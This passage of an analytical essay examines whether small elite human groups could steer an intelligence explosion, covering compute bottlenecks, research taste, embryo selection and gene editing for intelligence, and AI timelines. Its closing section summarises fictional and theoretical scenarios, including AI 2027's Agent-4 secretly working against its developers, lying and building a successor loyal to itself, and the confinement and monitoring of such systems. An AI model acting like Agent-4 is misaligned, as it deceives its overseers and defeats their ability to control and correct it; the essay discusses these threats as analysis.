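Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). That is about 2.5-fold a year, which could easily have come from many modest improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains from 2012 to 2023 to particular innovations. Most of the innovations they tested added little, but the move from an older type of network to the transformer accounted for most of the gains they could explain.

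One idea from eight people therefore seems to have mattered more than a long list of others, which counts against a pure version of Hanson's view. But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, from a useful improvement on hardware that fits in a basement to a revolutionary one in a data centre. Ideas like this help whoever has the most chips more than they help their inventors.

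### Tools, institutions and brains

A related objection is that people owe most of their ability to their surroundings. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the ability to solve problems with the available tools and techniques. Techne has improved enormously while brains have stayed much the same, and Jebari and Lundborg think techne also varies more between people than intelligence does.

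AlexNet, the program that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the current boom in neural networks, shows how much a small group can add and how much it depends on other people's work. Three people built it and trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. They used a learning method from the 1980s and more than a million labelled photographs that another team had collected with the help of thousands of online workers. A brilliant person in 1912 could not have built AlexNet, because the hardware, method and data did not exist yet. The Manhattan Project's famous physicists similarly relied on a huge industrial workforce.

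This explains why people can do more in the twenty-first century than they could in the nineteenth, but it explains less about the differences between people alive now. Everyone at a leading AI company has similar chips, colleagues and software, so these can't be the reason if some achieve far more than others. The objection is stronger against a group that works alone, which would have to buy or rebuild whatever it had left behind.

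Jebari and Lundborg themselves use the distinction to argue that machines would overtake people gradually and that human organisations could keep control of them. Gifted individuals have no special role in their conclusion.

### The computing bottleneck

AI researchers learn by running experiments, which use computing power, or compute. In economic terms, a laboratory produces research from labour and compute, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

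A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, makes the difference concrete. With equal weights on compute K and labour L, research output is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, so output is also 1, and labour then rises to 10 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. The average of 1 and 1/10 is 0.55, and output is the inverse of that, about 1.8. If σ is 2, ρ is ½. The average of 1 and √10 is about 2.08, and output is the square of that, about 4.3. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K times L, so output is about 3.2.

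| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double the output of a laboratory with fixed compute. A genius who did the ordinary work of ten people would face the same limit as ten ordinary people.

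*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first empirical estimate of this elasticity for leading AI companies. It uses 27 annual observations of wages, headcounts, chip prices and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years. Companies that can easily replace people with compute should have responded by buying much more compute per researcher, and by this measure they did. The estimated elasticity was 2.58. At that value, ten times the labour would produce about 4.6 times the output.

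Whitfill and Wu tried a second version because a discovery about small models may not hold for large ones. This version uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. The models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they get more experiments to run.

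Nobody knows which version is right, and the data are thin. The authors had a ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was reportedly one to three. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, when they calculated compute prices differently.

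An elasticity of 0.89 would be a mild bottleneck. In the equal-weights formula, ten times as much labour would raise output 2.9-fold, and no amount of labour could raise it more than a few hundredfold. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a set of equations for forecasting AI progress, uses a similar central value of about 0.87, based on judgement. In that model, coding ability matters less and less once experiments become the scarce input.

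Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could randomly vary how much labour and compute teams receive, or more cheaply ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could replace human research labour but leaves out experimental compute, which it warns could be the bottleneck.

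Companies' spending also suggests how much extra labour can add to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and other training that never directly became a public product. That is a ratio of nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three, although the two figures probably don't count the same things. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If companies spend their money sensibly, a 1 per cent increase in labour adds about a third of 1 per cent to research. If that share stayed constant, ten times the labour would produce only about 2.2 times the output.

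### Research taste

The bottleneck has less effect on people who choose better experiments. "Research taste" is the skill of setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. A researcher with twice the taste gets twice as much from each experiment, so her taste multiplies F instead of adding to L. With fixed compute and an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory would gain more from doubling its taste than from employing a hundred times as many people. Premise 2 therefore depends heavily on how much taste varies.

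The AI Futures Project estimates that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the research taste of the median one. This is an informed guess, and a survey that bears on it had only 12 respondents. The effect on a laboratory depends on who chooses the experiments. If five such people join 95 median researchers and everyone chooses their own, average taste rises by only about 14 per cent. If the five choose for everybody, it could rise by as much as 270 per cent. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, because senior researchers set directions but can't supervise every choice.

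Differences in pay are much larger. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts the pay of the best-known researchers above $30 million a year, more than ten times what most of their colleagues at leading laboratories earn. But pay may overstate differences in ability, because a small advantage can justify a very large salary when one person's work reaches a huge market and quantity can't replace quality. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by only 0.12 seconds, but he is far more famous than the runner-up.

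Both conditions hold in AI. A single improvement can reach nearly a billion ChatGPT users. Epoch AI imagines a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar would learn something useful from three of them, while a very good researcher would learn from only two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all learn from the same two. The superstar is only 1.5 times as good, but the laboratory has no other way to get the third result. Employers also pay for skill at managing a team and for knowledge of rivals' secret experiments. Pay is therefore a poor measure of how much taste varies, though it is good evidence that companies think taste is scarce.

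Averages may still understate how much the best people contribute. Jason Wei, in *AI research is a max-performance domain*, observes that AI researchers can succeed despite dozens of failed projects if they produce a seminal work every few years. He would judge a career by its best five works. Someone who is only slightly better on a typical day might be far more likely to have an important idea. But failed projects use compute too, so a laboratory with little compute can make fewer attempts.

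The essay *You can't skip exploration* traces research output to how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each and how well they choose the next one. Choosing well takes taste, which people develop largely by seeing results. A gifted newcomer with few chips would learn more slowly than a rival who sees a hundred results a week, and what she learned from small models might not hold for large ones.

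AI systems are now acquiring some of this skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 24 human experts and 20 AI models on eight AI research problems. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer wrote all the code. Each had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. If a model needed 10 chip-hours to reach a score that took the human 20, its taste counted as twice the human's.

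The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the human baseline, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The baseline was the best of at least two human attempts at each problem. An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for the human experts. The experts still handled noise better. The strongest of them measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Another leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

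These problems were small and easy to score, and somebody else had chosen them. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the two models they tested achieved at most about half their usual multiple, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The experts also had to work without AI advice, so the experiment doesn't show what an exceptional person and a strong model could achieve together.

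Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None of these counted as a new invention, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anybody to invent much. The ability to choose good experiments within a known problem is becoming something that any company, including an elite group's rivals, can buy. Exceptional people are more likely to remain distinctive in their choice of problems and their occasional new ideas, but nobody has measured how much researchers differ in those.

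### Small elite laboratories

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest attempt to build a company on premise 2. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators and OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build a safe superintelligence without selling other products first. The company raised $1 billion within months, when it had about ten employees, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. Investors were backing a handful of people, who still needed billions of dollars, largely for compute.

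In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that his company's disadvantage in research compute is smaller than it looks, because large companies use much of their compute to serve customers. He pointed out that AlexNet needed two graphics cards and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 chips, and said his company might not need the world's largest computer to show that a new idea works. Both examples support his argument about discovering ideas, but they don't show that a small laboratory can stay ahead once others learn of its idea. In both cases, larger companies did most of the later development.

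Suppose the small group has a tenth of a rival's compute but, with help from AI, matches the rival's research labour. Under the production function, its output would be 18 per cent of the rival's at an elasticity of 0.5, 32 per cent at 1 and 43 per cent at 2. To keep up, its taste would have to be 5.5, 3.2 or 2.3 times the rival's, respectively. A laboratory staffed entirely by people with 3.7 times the median taste could therefore keep up with a median rival if the elasticity were 1 or 2, but not if it were 0.5. Its actual rivals employ some of the best researchers in the world, so its advantage would be considerably smaller.

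If the small group also had only a tenth of the labour, it would produce a tenth as much at any elasticity, and would need ten times the taste to match its rival. Large organisations waste effort when their teams duplicate one another's work, which would narrow the gap. If ten times the research effort produced only √10, or 3.2, times the progress, the small group would advance at 32 per cent of its rival's pace instead of 10 per cent.

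An undiscovered idea could make these ratios irrelevant. If a new method reached superintelligence with a thousandth of the usual compute, the small laboratory would need only enough chips to run that method, however many its rivals had. After a more ordinary improvement, it would still have to compete with them on compute. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms make training compute and research compute more effective by the same proportion, so the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run stays the same.

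The group would also have to keep its idea secret. Small teams are vulnerable because each member knows so much of the plan and can leave, as Gross did when he moved from Safe Superintelligence to Meta in 2025. The group's power would also depend on who owns the machines it uses. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect an explosion based on software alone to concentrate power in the owners of AI chips and algorithms (*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*). Safe Superintelligence could own a decisive algorithm, but it has relied on chips from Google, which builds competing models.

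## Whether people smarter than any now living could be produced in time

Premise 3, that exceptional people will be available before superintelligent AI exists, is hard to satisfy only if directing an intelligence explosion requires people more capable than anyone now alive.

### Whether living geniuses are enough

The main reason to doubt that living people are smart enough is that alignment may be too hard for them. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser considered the hypothesis that only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build safe AI, while people with IQs between 130 and 170 could build unsafe AI given a few more decades, a lot of computing power, and trial and error. If the hypothesis is true, living researchers can start an intelligence explosion but can't choose the goals of the resulting AI.

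No one could recruit a team of people with IQs above 200. If intelligence follows a normal distribution, only about one person in 78 billion is above that level, so there is roughly a one in ten chance that even one is alive today. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), a researcher who writes as TsviBT sets a slightly higher target of many people seven standard deviations above the mean (an IQ of 205, or about one person in 780 billion). TsviBT expects that creating AI safely will require solving philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the few decades available, but doesn't aim higher than seven standard deviations because that would add risk.

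These thresholds are guesses. Test makers set IQ scores by comparing each person with a sample, and no sample contains anyone at 205, so that number only describes how rare such a person would be. Nobody has evidence that alignment becomes solvable at 205 but not at 160, a level that around 260,000 living people should reach.

Muehlhauser himself doubted the hypothesis. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out how to build safe AI in 50 to 150 years, if they studied the right problems and were not racing against people building unsafe AI. If they failed, he would blame a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either improves predictably with IQ above about 140. If he was right, a programme that selected for IQ might not produce more of the skills that were lacking.

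Yudkowsky and Soares make a better argument about judgement. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a researcher's belief that she has solved alignment is currently poor evidence that she has. They compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who reliably mistook their theories for knowledge of how to make gold. In most sciences, experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but a mistake about superintelligence might kill everyone before anybody could learn from it. They suggest that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

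The chance that a team is right when it believes it has succeeded does seem to be the quantity that matters. It is less clear that greater intelligence raises that chance enough. Isaac Newton was as able as almost anyone in history, yet he wrote about a million words on alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that Newton was below the level they have in mind, but then no one who has ever lived can be evidence of how people at that level would do.

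Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to first stop the development of more capable AI, and a large number of enhanced researchers to then work on alignment for years or decades. They reject the idea that enhanced people could win a six-year race against the AI industry, even if weaker AI had helped to enhance them. They say it is very uncertain whether their plan would work, and recommend it as one of several to invest in. They also expect modestly enhanced people to keep ordinary human motives, an assumption separate from the question of whether anyone can produce such people.

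### Choosing the best embryo

Embryo selection is the only genetic method already in use. In vitro fertilisation usually gives a couple several embryos, and a laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each. The laboratory then ranks the embryos by polygenic score, which predicts a trait from many genetic variants with small effects, and doctors implant the embryo with the highest score.

Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) estimated how much selecting embryos could raise IQ. It used the population's standard deviation (SD) of 15 IQ points and a finding that common genetic variants account for about half of the variance in adults' reasoning ability. Embryos with the same parents have only half as much genetic variance among them as the population does, so the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a quarter of the population's variance. Because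 the SD is the square root of the variance, their SD would be half of 15, or 7.5 points. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean, so the best of ten embryos should be 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, above the embryos' average.

That calculation assumes a score that captures the effect of every common variant perfectly. If a score explains a share R² of the variance in IQ, the expected gain is

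gain = d × 15 × √(R²/2),

where d is how far the best of the group lies above its mean in SDs. The table gives the gain in IQ points for three levels of accuracy. The first is close to what published scores achieved in 2019, the second is the figure that TsviBT gives for a later score, and the third is Shulman and Bostrom's ideal.

| Embryos | d | Score explains 5% | Score explains 12% | Score explains 50% |
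|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 | 11.9 | 24.3 |

A hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain, and doubling it through a better score takes four times the explained variance.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested the theory on real genomes in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men, simulated embryos from each pair, and ranked the embryos with a score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. The best of ten embryos was about 3 IQ points above the average, and the best of five, a typical number for one IVF cycle, was about 2.5 points above it.

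Families would often be disappointed even if the average gain was as predicted. In one of the paper's examples, parents of average IQ select the top-ranked of ten embryos using a more accurate score. The expected IQ is 106, but 95 per cent of outcomes fall between 88 and 125, and there is about a one in four chance that the child's IQ will be below 100. Karavani and colleagues also studied 28 large families with adult children. In most of them, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

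Real clinics also lose embryos that are abnormal, fail to implant or miscarry. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* uses records from two groups of patients to account for these losses, and estimates a gain of less than one IQ point with the best polygenic score of 2016. Scores have since improved, but *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical analysis by a blogger, puts the gain from ten embryos at 6 points at most, even with the best predictor the usual kind of genetic study could provide.

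According to Branwen, the first child whose parents' clinic used polygenic scores was born in mid-2020. That child is now six, so nobody can yet compare the adult abilities of selected children with the predictions. *How to Make Superbabies* describes how one company, Heliospect, nevertheless began quietly offering parents a ranking of their embryos that included predicted intelligence. Vesoulis, in *Unnatural Selection*, reports that some of the investors behind such companies see better embryos as an answer to the danger from AI. A gain of a few IQ points per child might matter a great deal over a whole population, but it would not give these investors what they want, because almost every selected child would still be well within the range of people already alive.

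### Many generations before one birth

Iterated embryo selection makes up for the small number of embryos by repeating the selection over several generations. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes Shulman and Bostrom's four steps. A laboratory picks the embryos with the best scores, then turns stem cells from them into sperm and eggs, which might take six months or less. It crosses these to make new embryos and repeats the process.

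If every round gained 11.5 points, the laboratory would need about nine rounds to raise the average by 105 points, or seven SDs. At two rounds a year, that would take less than five years. With a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance, a round gains 5.7 points, and the same increase would take about 18 rounds and nine years. In practice, later rounds would gain less, because selection uses up genetic variation. Repeated crossing within a small group also causes inbreeding, so the laboratory would need many donors or would have to use part of its selection to remove harmful recessive genes. Most parents would raise a child barely related to them.

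TsviBT favours similar methods that select during the formation of eggs and sperm, and estimates that, once the cell biology exists, they could raise a genome's score by ten SDs in a few months for roughly $100,000. The child's IQ would rise by only about three and a half SDs, because a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ has a correlation with it of √0.12, or about 0.35. TsviBT rounds the gain down to 50 points.

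An average IQ of 150 would be extraordinary, but it is far below the target of 205. The children would still differ from one another, with an SD of about 14 points, because of genes and circumstances that the score doesn't capture. If their IQs stayed normally distributed, about one in 20,000 would reach 205, so a team of 50 would require about a million children. If the score instead explained about half the variance, which was Shulman and Bostrom's ideal case, the same ten SDs of selection would bring the average child to 205, and a small group of children would be enough.

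Making the sperm and eggs is the main obstacle. Chemical marks on a cell's DNA determine which genes the cell uses, and an embryo can't develop normally if the marks are wrong. Natural eggs and sperm acquire the right marks as they form, and TsviBT calls reproducing this in the laboratory the main unsolved problem. Researchers have produced healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but doing the same with human cells has been harder. In 2025 a group at Oregon Health & Science University led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs, removed half the chromosomes and fertilised the results. About 9 per cent of the 82 eggs developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Iterated selection needs many generations in a row, and this experiment attempted only one.

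*Iterated embryo selection*, a reference article, cites a median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that the first child from stem-cell-derived sperm or eggs will be born by 2033. That birth would show that the biology works, but doctors would still have to learn whether the children stay healthy and whether errors build up over repeated rounds of selection.

### Why the predictions weaken far from known people

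A polygenic score summarises differences among existing people. There are no data from people seven standard deviations above the mean because there are no such people, and there are several reasons to expect the score to become less reliable well below that level.

Many of the variants in a score predict IQ only because people usually inherit them together with a nearby variant that affects the brain. Each time a laboratory makes new eggs and sperm, chromosomes exchange pieces, and some of these pairs separate. After ten rounds, part of the selection would have favored variants that no longer had a useful variant nearby.

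The data behind the scores are also crude. One of the large British samples that Branwen reviews measured reasoning with 13 multiple-choice questions, and people's results from two sittings correlated at only 0.65. A laboratory that selected very strongly on such a measure would be selecting for whatever helps people answer short tests, which might be only loosely related to the originality and judgement that alignment research needs.

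Scores, like Stephen Hsu's estimate of 100 SDs, also add up the effects of variants as if each were independent. This works well for ordinary people, whose genomes contain a mix of favourable and unfavourable variants. In a genome with almost only favourable variants, two that help separately might do nothing together, or cause harm.

TsviBT discusses a more general worry called Algernon's law, which holds that if a simple change improved brains without any drawback, evolution would probably have produced it already. Any change that raises intelligence therefore likely has a drawback or was out of evolution's reach. But some drawbacks may be acceptable now. Cheap food makes it easier to support a brain that uses more energy, and although evolution selected for offspring, people might accept having fewer children in exchange for more intelligence.

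Farm animals are the best evidence that large gains are possible. Modern meat chickens grow to several times the weight of 1950s breeds, far outside the range of their ancestors. But many of the heaviest birds have weak legs and hearts. Breeders also weighed the birds in every generation and could correct their methods as they went, whereas iterated selection would skip the generations in which anyone could measure the result. A careful programme could aim for an IQ of 130 first, then 150, and then higher, but each check would take about 20 years.

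### Editing genes

Gene editing changes DNA directly instead of waiting for a good combination to appear. Children were born in 2018 from embryos edited in China, but the scientist responsible was trying to change a single gene linked to HIV infection, and intelligence involves thousands of variants. Branwen points out that each edit would add little, that present methods can't safely make more than a few at once, and that editors must know exactly which variant causes an effect, while selection needs only a marker that predicts it. If each edit added a fifth of a point, a gain of 50 points would take 250 correct edits.

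Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and it could start with people who are already exceptional. TsviBT optimistically estimates a gain of at most two or three standard deviations, because many cells would not receive the edits, some of the genes are no longer active in adults, and the brain's periods of easiest learning are over. Even so, a gain of three standard deviations would take someone from an IQ of 160 to 205. People who start at 160 already have more of the helpful variants than most people, so they would probably gain less than average, but there are enough of them that a small project could choose its volunteers.

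That makes adult editing the most attractive method on paper for a small group, but no one has shown that it raises any adult's intelligence. Delivering editing molecules to billions of neurons is hard, and the molecules sometimes damage DNA. TsviBT also argues that developing any strong treatment for adults would take decades unless somebody funded it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Existing people's genomes provide a huge natural experiment for choosing embryos, but nothing equivalent exists for changing adult brains. A researcher who treats one volunteer and waits a year gets only one result. Animal tests can help show that a treatment is safe, but not that it makes people better philosophers.

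### Implants and emulations

Brain implants already let some paralysed people communicate or move a robot arm, by reading signals that a healthy person would send to muscles. Improving a healthy person's reasoning is much harder than restoring a lost ability. *SRG 4*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists his reasons for doubting that implants will produce superintelligence. Surgery is risky, eyes and ears already bring in information quickly, and the brain is probably limited by how fast it can process that information. Copying knowledge from one brain to another seems infeasible because every brain stores concepts in its own way.

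TsviBT adds that nobody knows what a computer should do with the signals to make the person think better, and proposes using electrodes to link distant parts of the same brain instead. Long-range wiring makes up about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that it matters for intelligence. TsviBT guesses that a large effect would need over a million connections. Present implants have fewer than ten thousand, and electrodes tend to kill more neurons than they record. If every tenfold increase takes several years of research, two increases might fit within a decade or so, but the implants would also have to stop destroying brain tissue.

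Whole brain emulation would give the largest gains, but neuroscientists know little about the processes inside neurons that take more than a few seconds, which are probably essential to learning. Partial success could also teach engineers how to build brain-like AI that is not a copy of any person. Even full success would not satisfy premise 3, because emulations count as AI here.

### Comparing the dates

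Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks that the technologies needed for the genetic route on a very large scale are 15 to 30 years from wide use. These are laboratory-made eggs and sperm, artificial wombs, better genetic scores and reliable editing of many genes. The first children would then need at least 20 years to grow up, and several more to solve anything important. He concludes that a biological intelligence explosion is at least 40 to 50 years away, or roughly 2066 to 2076.

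He puts the cost of each child at about $100,000, the present price of in vitro fertilisation and a surrogate mother. At that price, a trillion dollars a year, about what technology companies spend on data centres, would pay for ten million children. A thousand children would cost $100 million, plus the research to develop the method. A single billionaire could afford that, but spending more wouldn't make the children grow up faster.

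A small project could start sooner than Millidge's dates suggest, because it could use surrogate mothers instead of artificial wombs and wouldn't have to make its methods cheap and routine. TsviBT is also more optimistic about the genetics and considers the choice of genome "already solved well enough", which leaves cell biology as the main delay. If the first child from laboratory-made eggs or sperm is born in 2033, as Metaculus forecasts, and a secretive or well-connected group carries out iterated selection five years later, the first children from that selection would turn 20 in 2058. That is about a decade earlier than Millidge's range, but it allows no time for failures or safety trials.

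Most forecasts made in 2026 for automated AI research, meaning AI research done by AI systems with little human help, are much earlier. OpenAI, in *Research Acceleration* (2026), aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when a child conceived today would be less than a year old. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Both forecasts come from companies that want to build these systems, and neither refers to superintelligence, which might take much longer.

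Outside forecasters give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked experts when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The median expert expected this in 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. The institute has warned that its experts tend to underestimate progress. Even 2050 would be too soon for children born in 2038, who would be only 12 then.

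TsviBT's 2026 essay *New cause area* calls for more money for genetic methods and argues against being more than 80 per cent sure that AI will overtake people within 15 years. TsviBT grants elsewhere that if AI does overtake people that soon, genetic methods will be almost useless. A commenter on the essay estimated a wait of 20 to 25 years, since an enhanced child has to become a working researcher, and thought it more sensible to work on alignment directly. The commenter also suggested building safe AI first and then asking it to enhance people. That might be good for people, but it gives up on having enhanced humans direct the explosion.

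### What a late arrival is worth

A slow programme would matter only if superintelligence takes much longer than expected, and a median date does not show how likely that is. TsviBT illustrates this with a constant yearly risk. If superintelligence has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived after t years is 0.95ᵗ. The median arrival time is then about 13.5 years, but there is a 13 per cent chance that it takes more than 40 years and an 8 per cent chance that it takes more than 50.

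| Yearly chance of superintelligence | 25 years free | 40 years free | 50 years free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 45% | 36% |
| 5% | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 10% | 7% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Achieving enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 would therefore help in about 5 per cent of cases. TsviBT treats this as a 5-point reduction in the risk of human extinction, which is too generous because it assumes that superintelligence would be fatal without enhanced people and that their arrival would reliably prevent extinction. If there were a one in ten chance that both were true, the benefit would be half a percentage point. That might still justify a modest research budget, since very few people work on the problem now.

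The yearly chance of superintelligence arriving is unlikely to be constant. Suppose present methods have a 50 per cent chance of producing it within ten years, and that if they fail, researchers will need a new idea and the yearly chance will drop to 2 per cent. Superintelligence is then more likely in the first ten years than under a constant yearly chance of 5 per cent, which gives 40 per cent over that period. Yet there is also a 27 per cent chance that it takes more than 40 years, about twice the chance under the constant rate. Someone can therefore expect superintelligence very soon and still have good reason to prepare for a world in which it comes late.

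Enhancement could also speed up AI development. Muehlhauser expected powerful enhancement methods to spread widely and accelerate science, including work on unsafe AI. He thought they would be hard to keep secret unless they had a drawback that only dedicated people would accept, such as a 10 per cent risk of cancer. Any argument for enhancement based on the table would have to allow for a higher yearly chance of superintelligence once the first enhanced adults started work, or earlier if they were brilliant enough to contribute as teenagers.

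### What a long pause would change

A pause in AI development would affect the timing more than any plausible advance in biology. Suppose the chance of superintelligence arriving in a given year is 5 per cent without a pause and zero during one. The chance of 40 years passing without superintelligence is then 13 per cent with no pause, 36 per cent with a 20-year pause and 60 per cent with a 30-year pause. An imperfect pause would also help. If governments kept the yearly chance at 1 per cent for all 40 years, the chance of getting through them without superintelligence would be 67 per cent.

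Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right to put the pause first. The pause would have to last much longer than a delay for safety tests, though, and several generations of political leaders would have to maintain it. It would also have to allow genetics and medicine to continue, perhaps with the help of specialised AI, while preventing that AI from becoming more general. Public opinion would be another obstacle. *Iterated embryo selection* cites three surveys in which 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. In vitro fertilisation was similarly unpopular before the first birth in 1978 and became much more popular afterwards, so these attitudes might change over a long pause.

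A long pause would also give unenhanced researchers more time. Muehlhauser estimated that they would need 50 to 150 years to solve alignment if they weren't in a race, and a 40-year pause would cover most of the lower figure. If he was right, a pause long enough for enhancement would also reduce the need for it. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that ordinary researchers can't reliably recognise a correct solution, the extra decades would mainly let those researchers become confident in a wrong one.

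## How a small group could steer an explosion driven by AI

Superintelligent AI may well arrive before any enhanced person is old enough to work on it. AI systems would then drive the intelligence explosion, but a few people might still steer it (premise 4). They would have to hold the right positions when the explosion starts and keep them while it lasts.

### What steering requires

A lead over rivals lets a group refuse to proceed for a time without falling behind. Suppose the closest rival is six months behind and moves at the same speed. The group can delay for a total of six months before the rival catches up, whether for one long investigation or many short ones. Automated research makes the same lead less useful. If AI speeds up both projects tenfold, the group still has six months, but each month produces as much new work to check as ten months did before.

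The group also needs control of computing power. AI systems run on chips, so anyone who can switch off the chips can stop the group's work. The chips' owner can do this to a company that rents them, and the government of the country where the chips are located can do it even to a company that owns them.

To know when to use its veto, the group has to understand what its systems are doing, or at least find out about serious problems while there is still time to fix them. It doesn't have to follow every line of code, just as a hospital director doesn't have to follow every operation.

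The systems must also stop when the group tells them to. Switching off one data centre is easy, but stopping a system is much harder if it has copies elsewhere or if banks and armies have come to rely on it.

These requirements conflict. Careful checking uses up the lead. More chips extend the lead but also produce more work that needs checking, and a group that takes on partners to get those chips gives more people a veto.

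### Three scenarios

The opening of Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), also published in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, tells the story of a small group that succeeds completely. The Omega Team works in secret inside a larger company. Its AI, Prometheus, is weak at social tasks but very good at programming AI systems. The team starts it at nine on a Friday morning, and by two in the afternoon its fifth version far exceeds their benchmarks. Prometheus first earns up to $1 million a day from small online tasks. Within three months, its films and series bring in more than $100 million a day. The team spends the money on technology firms and news channels, and an alliance of companies under its control gradually takes over the work of national governments.

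Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers the general case of a project that gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. He thought a small project might gain it, since the last missing piece of AI could be an insight rather than a huge investment. The outcome depends on how far ahead the project is and how long the explosion takes. A rival six months behind never gets to compete if the explosion takes a week, but if it takes three years, the rival begins its own when the leader is only a sixth of the way through.

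*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a fictional American company where AI systems do nearly all the research. Staff find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is working against them, and the committee in charge, made up of company leaders and government officials, must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that is loyal to it, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other the committee slows down, and researchers isolate the copies of Agent-4 from one another, catch it lying and replace it with systems whose reasoning people can read.

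| Requirement | Omega Team | Bostrom's small project | *AI 2027* committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over rivals | Complete, because no rival knows about Prometheus | Longer than the explosion lasts | About two months |
| Computing power | A private cluster, later secret data centres | Enough to finish the explosion | More than any rival company has |
| Understanding of the AI | Too little to trust the programs it writes | Not guaranteed | Depends on weaker AI systems that monitor Agent-4 |
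| Ability to stop the AI | Physical isolation from the internet | Confinement, which may fail | A vote, if the committee acts in time |

The Omegas confine Prometheus strictly. It has no internet connection and can only send messages and documents to a single computer. When it writes a program for use outside, the team runs the program in a simulated computer that takes in one file, outputs one file and is wiped before the next task. They even choose not to sell computer games, because a game needs full access to the player's machine.

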